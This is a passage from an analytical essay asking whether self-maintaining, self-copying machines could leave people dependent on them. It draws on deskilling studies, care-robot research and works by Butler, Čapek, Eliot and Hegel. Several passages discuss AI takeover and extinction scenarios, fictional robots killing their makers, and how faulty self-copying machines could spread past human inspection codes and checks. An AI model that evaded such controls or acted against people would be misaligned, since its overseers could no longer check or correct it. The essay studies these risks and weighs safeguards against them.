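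The agreement between the other four runs is also weaker evidence than it looks. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their forecasts are not independent. The time spans came from Yamakawa's scale, which he had based on an earlier experiment of the same kind, using a model whose training data ended in September 2021. Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions too much, though he adds that human forecasts without clear reasoning may be no better. He also thinks the ratings don't account for how quickly AI could speed up research into its own learning methods.

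### What forecasts can show

Nobody appears to have surveyed a large group of experts on Cotra's test. Surveys of AI researchers usually cover when machines could outperform people at every task, but not whether anyone would have built enough of them. Other work treats self-sufficiency as a condition without estimating when machines might meet it. According to The Sociable, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, list the ability to survive without human maintainers among four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. A RAND scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that causing extinction would not be easy.

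Forecasters have moved their dates for related events both later and earlier. In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, machines kill everyone by mid-2030. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that an update moved superintelligence to 2034 and gave no new date for that ending. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, though he called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

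Forecasters can test their judgement on questions that are settled sooner. Cotra's predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high for AI test scores and much too low for revenue. She expected leading AI companies to be earning about $17 billion a year by December. They were earning about $30.5 billion, though she suspects that her starting figure was too low. These results show how well she predicts measured trends a year ahead, but they are little evidence of how well she predicts an event with no precedent. Her ten-year forecast cannot be proved wrong before 2036.

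The reasons behind the dates are easier to check than the dates themselves. Over the next two or three years, Cotra would watch how fast robot hands improve, how many humanoids manufacturers build and how well robots cope with unfamiliar situations. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoids. He says a rapid rise in their number would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. UBTECH's sales of full-size humanoids rose twentyfold within a year, which is some evidence against his forecast, but sales alone do not show maintenance costs or which jobs the robots can take over.

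If chip plants became much more automated without using humanoid robots, Cotra would see progress towards self-sufficiency. But Lee would expect people to keep doing the last 1% of the work, because specialised machines usually leave some jobs to a person.

Cotra also wants researchers to map the whole system that produces AI and count how many people it still needs. She guesses tens of millions. Repeating the count every few years would show whether the number was falling and which jobs remained. She expects a period when even this count would be ambiguous, because people would still be doing scattered tasks and nobody would be sure whether machines could replace them.

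## Studies of people who rely on machines

The count that Cotra proposes would measure how many people the machines still need. The third premise of the argument concerns the opposite need: that people rely on machines, and will rely on them more as they grow old. Someone can depend on a machine in three ways:

- They have lost a skill that they could relearn, like a driver who always follows satellite navigation and can no longer find the way without it.
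- The machine provides a service that other people could provide, such as lifting a frail person out of bed.
- Nobody could do the machine's work or build another one.

A driver who relies on a navigation device can learn to read a map again, and a relative or nurse can take over from a lifting machine, though both take time and money. People would be unable to give up a machine only if nobody could do its work or replace it.

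### Doctors who look for polyps with AI

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the clinics used AI on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

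Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards they did so in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. If AI caused the fall, it weakened a well-established skill within months.

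With AI switched on, doctors at the clinics found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before the clinics had AI. Lost skill can explain this only if the AI helped little, but in randomised trials the detection rate had been about eight percentage points higher with such systems. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit, because doctors in them may already have become worse at working unaided.

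A heavier workload is another possible explanation. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study has no data on how long each inspection took.

The fall was also mostly among the five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. This accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, and some of the drop may have occurred because an unusually good three months were followed by ordinary ones.

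*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection from the published correspondence, that other measures did not fall significantly. This is convincing for advanced adenomas, which stayed at about 0.06 per examination. It is less convincing for adenomas of all kinds, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43 per examination, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

A Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors stop using AI altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian and Polish rates are not directly comparable.

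| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, on days between AI days | Without AI, after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary, because it appeared in doctors who were still using AI on other days. If so, it would be more like a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. But the experienced Norwegians did no better with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it, in which case using it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

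*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a study by a Japanese group in which 53 doctors worked both with and without AI for three years. Those with high detection rates at the start got better at unaided examinations, and the rest showed no significant change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

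### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Researchers have studied the same problem in pilots for much longer. In a 1971 experiment, people learned to fly by instruments, stopped for four months and then took a test. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of where they were.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in working airline pilots. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different automatic systems turned off. They mostly handled the aircraft well, though only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls turned off.

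The pilots had more trouble working out where they were and what to do next. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the approach without a significant error, and three descended below the minimum altitude. When the experimenters blocked the airspeed sensors, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but 15 still set off the warning that the aircraft was about to stall, and half set it off at least four times.

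A real failure of this kind preceded the crash of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009. The New Atlantis' *The Tools of Their Tools*, a review of Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage*, recounts how ice blocked the sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the first officer pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. All 228 people on board died. The review also accepts that automation has tended to make flying safer, so pilots can lose skill even as accidents become rarer.

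Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before they began using automation, so some of the errors may reflect skills that were never strong. The pilots whose thoughts wandered most made the most navigation errors. Inattention may have let their skills fade, or inattentive people may navigate badly anyway.

Pilots' manual flying skills can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or time since flight school. This suggests that practice would restore the skill, but the study did not test this by retraining pilots.

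Pilots may not notice the decline in their manual flying skills. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a test in which 30 airline pilots performed five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed their skills were still high, but their flying fell below the American licensing standard on all five. Even pilots who know they need practice may avoid it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some do not fly by hand because they fear triggering alerts in the system that monitors their flights.

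### Experiments with AI assistants

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers an exact definition of the effect that these studies are trying to measure:

skill effect = unaided performance after using AI − unaided performance if the person had never used it

A negative result means deskilling. Estimating the effect requires a comparison group that never gets the AI, because people's skills also change for other reasons. None of the colonoscopy studies had such a group. Experiments with chatbots often have one, but they usually last minutes or weeks rather than years.

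*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with 11 fraction problems while others worked alone. The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had been able to use GPT-5 solved 71% of these, and the others solved 77%. A similar earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules for excluding weak participants probably removed more of them from the group without AI.

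How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had it:

| Group in the second experiment | Problems solved without AI at the end |
|---|---|
| Mostly asked the AI for answers | 65% |
| Mostly asked for hints or explanations | 76% |
| Had the AI but did not use it | 89% |
| Never had the AI | 77% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these differences do not prove that asking for answers is harmful. Those who ignored the AI did better than those who never had it, although both groups worked unaided. This suggests that the people who ignored it were more able or more motivated to begin with. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles that has the same problem. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked.

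The AI users' loss in the fraction experiment is real, but it may reflect missed practice rather than forgetting, because the comparison group had just solved 11 problems on their own. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that experiments like this do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

Using AI while learning something new lowered test scores in one experiment and raised them in another. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews the first, by Shen and Tamkin, in which software engineers used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library. They scored 17% lower on a later quiz than engineers who learned without it, and did not finish significantly faster. In the second, with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a student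 from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain ideas, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

### Fewer workers for each older person

Many people need help as they age, and practice cannot remove that need. Demographers often track this need by the number of people aged 15 to 64 for each person aged 65 or over. United Nations projections from 2024 imply that the world figure will fall from more than six to about four by 2050. Japan's figure is already only two, and its national population institute projected in 2023 that it would be 1.4 in 2050 and about 1.3 in 2070. South Korea's figure was about four in 2022, and the country expects it to be slightly below one in 2072.

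These ratios overstate the problem in some ways. About a quarter of Japanese people over 65 have jobs, most people in their late sixties need no care, and medical treatments that slowed ageing would reduce the need further. Forecasts of the care workforce are a more direct measure. Japan's health ministry estimates that the country will need 2.72 million care workers in 2040, up from 2.15 million in 2022. Because the working-age population will shrink, the share of it that works in care would have to rise from about 2.9% to 4.4%. That would be expensive and difficult but possible, so even in Japan, people could in principle provide the help that older people will need.

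### Robots in care homes

Japan has subsidised care robots for more than a decade, yet most care homes have adopted them slowly. In a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 care providers, only about 10% had introduced any. Simple devices have since spread further. In a government-commissioned survey in the 2022 financial year, about 30% of residential facilities had monitoring equipment, such as bed sensors that alert staff when a resident gets up, but only about 10% had machines that help to lift people.

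The anthropologist James Wright spent several months at a Japanese care home that was trying out three robots, and saw why machines go unused. Staff gave up a lifting machine within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. A humanoid robot led exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it, copy its movements and repeat its instructions. A robotic seal called Paro entertained some residents, but one became so attached to it that she would not eat or go to bed without it. Staff also had to clean, charge, move and store the robots. Wright's findings from one home cannot represent all of Japan, but any home using such robots would have these chores.

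Larger studies suggest that robots can help without replacing staff. The economists Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston surveyed Japanese nursing homes repeatedly and found that those adopting robots later employed more people and had less trouble keeping them. The homes also used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure sores. Well-run homes may be more likely to buy robots, which could explain part of these results. In an earlier study, the same economists reduced that problem by using differences in regional subsidies, and again found that robots increased employment, mainly of staff on flexible contracts.

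The benefits to residents are harder to attribute to the robotics. An Australian trial gave 415 people with dementia either the robotic seal Paro, the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or usual care. Residents talked more to the working seal than to the inactive one and paid it more attention, but a standard measure of agitation showed no difference between the groups.

In all these homes, people could do the robots' tasks themselves, and they usually had to help the robots do them. The robots supplied a small part of the care that residents depended on.

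### When nobody could take over

None of these studies involved machines that maintain themselves. Engineers service the autopilots, programmers update the polyp detectors and care staff charge the robots. The findings on memory should still apply to self-maintaining machines, because a pilot forgets an unused procedure whoever services the autopilot. The effect might be stronger with such machines. Carr argues, according to The New Atlantis, that people pay less attention as automation becomes more reliable. A machine that almost never failed would also give them few chances to practise.

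The care-home results apply less well to self-maintaining robots. Staff abandoned robots partly because they had to clean, charge and move them, which self-maintaining robots would do for themselves. Low use today is therefore weak evidence of how much people would come to rely on more capable machines.

It is hard to find anyone today who depends on a machine that people could not replace. A dialysis patient needs a machine because no number of nurses could filter blood by hand, but people can build another one, so the patient also depends on factory workers. If machines took over the factory and people forgot how to run it, people could no longer replace the dialysis machine.

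Lost skills could lead to this within a working lifetime. Suppose a trade has equal numbers of workers at every age from 25 to 65, and nobody enters it after machines take over. Half the workers would retire within 20 years and all of them within 40. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls the remedy for deskilling straightforward in principle, because people only have to resume the practice they gave up. That works for a doctor whose colleagues still know the job. Once everyone who could teach the trade had died, people would have to relearn it from manuals and by trial and error, which Lee thinks could take decades for chip plants.

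Preventing this would not take many people. A country would have to train 25 people a year to keep 1,000 practitioners who each work for 40 years. But they would need equipment to practise on and someone willing to pay for work that machines already did better. Some might also avoid practising, as some airline pilots do even though flying is still their job.

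## Arguments about one-sided dependence on machines

People who could no longer do a machine's work, or build another one, might still be safe if the machine also depended on them. *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler printed in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, predicts that people will become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expected machines to treat people well because machines would need people to help them give birth, feed them, heal them when they were sick, and bury their dead or turn the remains into new machines.

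He compared this with the way people depend on animals. If every animal in Great Britain except humans died, and foreign trade stopped, a terrible number of people would die too. If humanity disappeared, machines would do as badly or worse. But he added that machines would depend entirely on people only until they had reproductive organs of their own. He thought people might well help them develop these, because doing so was in people's interest. The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine.

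It is unclear how much of this Butler meant. Atmore's *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'* (2014) calls *Erewhon*, the later novel that reuses the letter's ideas, an exercise in irony. In 1865 the same newspaper printed a second letter, which treated machines as extensions of the human body instead of a rival species, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines. The argument is worth testing even if Butler did not believe it.

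Butler's argument is weakest in its comparison with livestock. A farmer who needs hens has a reason to keep enough of them alive and laying, but not to keep an old hen that has stopped laying or to give any hen a pleasant life. Butler claims that eating meat has made animals happier on the whole, which few readers would accept of a modern battery farm. Being needed protects only the useful members of a group, and only as far as their usefulness requires. Machines that depended on human mechanics would lose nothing by neglecting people too old to work.

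*Erewhon* (1872) develops the argument in three chapters called "The Book of the Machines". They present the work of a philosopher who persuades his country to give up most of its machinery. He calculates that people would die out within six weeks if they lost all their machines, all knowledge of mechanics and all machine-made food. He also thinks machines already have a reproductive system, since other machines make them. He compares people's role in this to that of the bee that pollinates red clover, and the designers of RepRap later used the same comparison for their printer.

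Some of his fellow citizens reply that people have nothing to fear as long as they are useful to machines. He does not dispute that people might live comfortably, but he rejects the argument because he would lose his self-respect if he believed that anything could surpass his descendants. One objection to depending on machines is therefore that they might treat people badly, and another is that dependence would be degrading even if they treated people well.

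Atmore reads the philosopher as starting from mutual dependence, like that between the human body and its microbes, and moving to a relation in which people survive only because machines allow it. But in the passage Atmore quotes for the later stage, people still rear, feed and heal the machines, so in the novel machines can gain power over people while still needing them.

### The last bargaining chip

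In Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, first performed in 1921, people try to bargain with something the robots need. The robots are workers made of artificial flesh. They do most of the work in the factory that makes them, but the formula for their living material exists only in a manuscript that the human managers keep in a safe. When the robots rebel and surround the factory, a manager named Busman proposes to trade the manuscript for safe passage by sea. Without the manuscript, he says, no robots will be left in twenty years.

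The others agree to sell, but the general manager's wife had burnt both copies that morning. She wanted to shut down the factory because people, no longer needed for work, had stopped having children. The robots kill everyone except one builder. Within a year they have mined a billion tons of coal and filled their storage space with goods, but they cannot make new robots. They have almost complete closure but will die out because they lack one ingredient, just as NASA's lunar factory would stop multiplying without chips.

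In *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a later chapter of the history of self-reproducing machines, the formula is the humans' only bargaining chip. The robots need it but kill the people anyway. A bargaining chip protects its holder only if the other side understands what it needs before acting. Each side must also trust the other to keep the bargain, but Busman wants to shell the factory once the ship has left. Even an honest sale would have worked only once, because robots with the formula could have copied themselves without further help.

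Labour gives people more bargaining power, because workers can withhold it repeatedly. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who listed the technologies that machines would need to survive alone, regards human upkeep of computers and robots as a source of bargaining power that would disappear once machines could do it themselves. Until then, its strength depends on which side can wait longer. If processors fail at a constant rate and last six years on average, a six-week strike at every chip plant would leave machines with 98% of their processors, whereas a walkout at the power stations could stop most computers within days. People's position would therefore weaken once robots could run power stations, long before robots could make chips.

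A walkout at the power stations would also shut down people's own hospitals and water pumps. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that societies have little choice about becoming this dependent on machines, because those that automate grow richer and stronger. A country that gave up technological progress would be defeated by its rivals' armies or outcompeted by its trading partners' industries. Machines could then become indispensable without anyone deciding that they should. The argument is convincing for weapons and exports, but less so for nursing or teaching, where a country could keep people in charge without falling far behind its rivals.

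### When machines mend and copy themselves

George Eliot's *Shadows Of The Coming Race* (1879) describes a conversation about people losing this bargaining power. An optimist named Trost says that machines can never replace people because they depend on people to build and tend them: "When we cease, they cease." The narrator answers that if machines need less tending as they improve, as Trost himself has argued, they might eventually supply, repair and reproduce themselves, and natural selection would then drive people out. The narrator expects people to have grown feeble by then from lack of work, a much larger decline than the loss of skill that researchers have measured.

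The narrator's three capacities would replace nearly all the human services listed in the 1863 letter. Machines that gathered their own fuel would not need people to supply it. Self-repair would remove the need for people to fix them, and self-copying would remove the need for people to build new ones. Machines that recycled scrap could also dispose of those that no longer worked.

People would probably lose these jobs one at a time, and the machines would need human workers until the last job was gone. But as the jobs disappeared, fewer people would have any bargaining power. If robots could do everything except make chips, they would no longer need the work of millions of mechanics and miners, while the staff of a few chip plants could still stop the machine population from growing by refusing to work. Everyone else would then depend on those few people as well as on the machines.

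Machines that no longer need people would lose a reason to treat them kindly, but that alone would not give the machines a reason to harm them. Eliot's narrator has to invoke natural selection to argue that self-sufficient machines would lead to human extinction, and says at the end that nobody really believes the argument's premises.

### Masters who no longer do the work

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel described a master who comes to depend on his servant. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), two people each want the other to recognise them as free and independent. They fight, and one gives in for fear of death and becomes the servant. The master gains less than he expected, because recognition is worth little from someone he does not regard as an equal. The servant learns skill and discipline by working on things, and can see in the finished products that he has changed the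 world. The master, who seemed independent, only consumes these products, relying on the servant's work and learning nothing from it.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh applies this to automation in *The tragedy of the master* (2015). He argues that the main problem is that people remain masters, rather than that machines will enslave them, as others have long warned. Automation threatens to make people vulnerable, because they rely on it, and alienated, because machines deal with the natural world for them. It may also make them "automated" themselves.

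Coeckelbergh defines work as mixing one's labour with nature. A person watching a screen does not do this, so supervising a machine does not keep them in touch with physical things. Repairing the machine counts as work and takes practical know-how. A surgeon who operates by remote control also stays closer to the work than one who leaves the operation to a robot. By this reasoning, a self-repairing machine would take away one of the last jobs that kept its owner in touch with physical things. Better control over machines would not help, because the owner would lose that job even if the machine always obeyed.

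Coeckelbergh himself doubts the comparison, questioning its language of slavery and its assumptions about how people relate to technology. He still finds the comparison useful for drawing attention to relations between people, such as who gains power from automation and who loses a job.

These doubts are well grounded, because Hegel's servant wants recognition, fears death and develops through work, and none of this need be true of a welding robot. The master might then lose something without anyone else gaining from it. Hegel's master also leaves all the work to someone else, whereas a person who owns a dishwasher can spend the evening building a table. Whether automation alienates people depends partly on what they do with the time it saves.

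### Needing a machine and being ruled by it

One-sided dependence on machines does not by itself put them in charge. People cannot live without the sun, and a patient may need a pacemaker more urgently than any other machine, but neither controls the decisions of those who depend on it. Dependence gives one party power over another if that party can withhold something the other needs and cannot get elsewhere, and can demand obedience in return for supplying it. In a village that relies on a pump for water, the company that owns the pump can have this kind of power, but the pump itself cannot.

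If machines follow their owners' orders, people who depend on the machines in practice depend on the owners. Damon Binder gives this kind of warning about the automated economy he describes. Governments now need their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, so citizens can put pressure on them by refusing. If a government gets 90% of its revenue from people's work, a strike by a tenth of the workforce costs it about 9% of its revenue. If it gets 5% from people's work and the rest from robot factories, the same strike costs it 0.5%.

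Oil-rich governments are a partial comparison, since they can raise most of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes governments less answerable to the public. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that it matters whether citizens can control their government before it stops needing their work.

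In *Robot* (1999), Moravec proposed that such a government tax automated companies to pay for pensions, and gradually lower the pension age until people received them from birth. People would then depend on machines for everything they bought, but would live comfortably as long as voters controlled the tax laws and the machines obeyed them.

A machine that needs no people may still work for them, because what it needs to run is separate from what its designers built it to do. A self-repairing, solar-powered lighthouse would need neither a keeper nor ships, but it would still guide ships. Similarly, many adults support elderly parents they no longer need. By contrast, the robots in *R.U.R.* killed people even though they needed them.

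Self-copying makes it harder to keep machines working for people, because copies can differ from the original, and machines that used no resources on people could put more into copying themselves. Such a fault would spread little during a period of rapid growth, because the sunlight reaching Earth would allow only roughly ten doublings. If one machine in a thousand had the fault, and the faulty machines doubled ten times while the others doubled nine times, the faulty share would rise from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

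After that, most new machines would replace old ones. If the faulty machines left 10% more successors in each generation, they would be in the majority after about 65 generations, or 650 years if a machine lasted ten years. Regular inspection could catch them long before then, if someone still did it. Machines that took resources by force would spread much faster, so inspectors might have much less time to find them. Natural selection is therefore a strong reason to check copies, but it does not make human extinction inevitable.

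### Ageing people and a population that renews itself

The third premise of the argument is that people will need machines more as they grow old. This is true of many individuals, but not of humanity as a whole, because children replace their parents. If births matched deaths and everyone lived to exactly 80, about 19% of people (15 ÷ 80) would always be over 65, with three people aged 20 to 65 for each of them. The need for care would therefore not grow over time.

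Like humanity, a population of robots could last indefinitely if it replaced its losses, which would require full closure. A human population needs about 2.1 children per woman to keep its numbers steady. At 1.5, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before, and the tenth generation after the present one would be less than 4% as large as the present one. A population can therefore disappear without its members ageing any faster. In Čapek's play, people stop having children before the robots rebel.

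However, people take longer to replace than robots. A factory can load a trained control program into a new robot on its first day, while a new engineer needs at least two decades of upbringing and education. Ageing matters for the human population mainly because the people who know how to run things eventually die, and teaching can make up for the lost knowledge.

Institutions also last longer than their members. A ninety-year-old owner may be too ill to check what her robot is doing, but her family, a company or a court can take over. Together they could supervise a machine for centuries. This does little to protect a frail person alone with a care robot, since a relative or inspector might arrive too late. One-sided dependence is therefore a more immediate problem for some individuals than for humanity as a whole.

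### Responses and their costs

People could keep control of one part or step that the machines need, as RepRap's designers did by leaving assembly to the owner. It would have to be something that machines could neither replace nor stockpile. Chips come closest today, but machines could run for years on the chips they already had.

Requiring a human step in the production of each robot is easier than guarding a part that robots need. For example, robots could be designed to start only after a person had inspected them and entered a code. At ten minutes per robot, a million robots a year would need about 83 full-time inspectors, and a billion would need about 83,000. The wages would be affordable, but inspectors who saw thousands of good robots in a row might stop looking closely. The code would also protect nobody if machines could build a robot that worked without one. And whoever controlled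 the codes would have power over everyone who needed robots.

People could also preserve the skills to take over, which would help whether machines failed or disobeyed. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live underground and rely on a single machine for all their bodily needs. The machine repairs itself until its mending apparatus falls into disrepair, and the story ends in catastrophe without any rebellion.

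Keeping 1,000 practitioners in each of the 402 industries in Binder's tables would take about 400,000 people and 10,000 trainees a year. In the United States, that is about one worker in 400. These people could teach others, but they could not keep the whole economy running in the meantime. Their equipment would probably cost more than their wages, because chip engineers need a working chip plant to practise in. Lost knowledge is easier to recover in *Erewhon*. The enemies of machinery burn the manuals and workshops, but scholars centuries later work out from the remains what each machine did.

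In the novel's less optimistic account, the country fights a civil war over banning machines and loses half its population. The philosopher who proposes the ban admits that giving up steam power suddenly would be like doubling the population with no extra food. A limit on self-copying alone would be much less disruptive, since factories could go on making robots with human help. But Moravec's point about competition applies, because a country that ignored the limit might grow faster than one that obeyed it.

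Inspectors would also have to visit more often than the machines doubled. If hidden machines doubled every year and inspectors came every five years, there could be 32 times as many by the next visit. Moravec also argued against stopping technological progress on the grounds that an epidemic or an asteroid would sooner or later destroy a humanity that lacked the means to prevent it. This is a good argument against a general ban but a poor one against limiting self-copying, since people could develop vaccines and deflect asteroids with machines that cannot copy themselves.

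Treating ageing would reduce the need for care and give experts longer to pass on what they know. So far, trials in people have had only modest results. Even a fully successful treatment would not restore skills that nobody practised. People who could not run a power station would still need one, however healthy they were. Longer lives could also worsen dependence on owners and rulers by keeping the same ones in control for longer.

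Marvin Minsky wanted people to become replaceable themselves, in mind as well as body. In his 1994 essay on whether robots will inherit the Earth, he cited the psychologist Thomas Landauer's estimate that people store about two bits a second in long-term memory. At that rate for 12 hours a day, a century of learning comes to about 400 megabytes, which would fit on a compact disc:

2 bits × 43,200 seconds a day × 36,500 days ≈ 3.2 billion bits

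This estimate measures what people can later recall, and a working copy of a brain may need far more information. Storing one bit for each of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections would take about 30,000 times as much data, and nobody knows whether one bit per connection would be enough. Even if the copying worked, philosophers would disagree about whether the result was the same person or a new one with the same memories.

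Minsky's proposal would also leave people more dependent on industry in one respect. Someone with a biological brain can live through a week without electricity, but a mind running on chips would stop as soon as its backup power ran out. It would need chip factories and power stations for as long as it lived, and would be independent only if it could run them itself or rely on whoever did.

Minsky thought that robots would inherit the Earth, but as humanity's children. If everyone followed his proposal, people and machines would no longer be separate groups, so it would make little sense to ask which needed the other. But some people would probably refuse, and their dependence on machines would still be one-sided. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, the British scientist J. D. Bernal suggested in 1929 that humanity might split into two races in this way, one following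 a natural path and the other a technological one.
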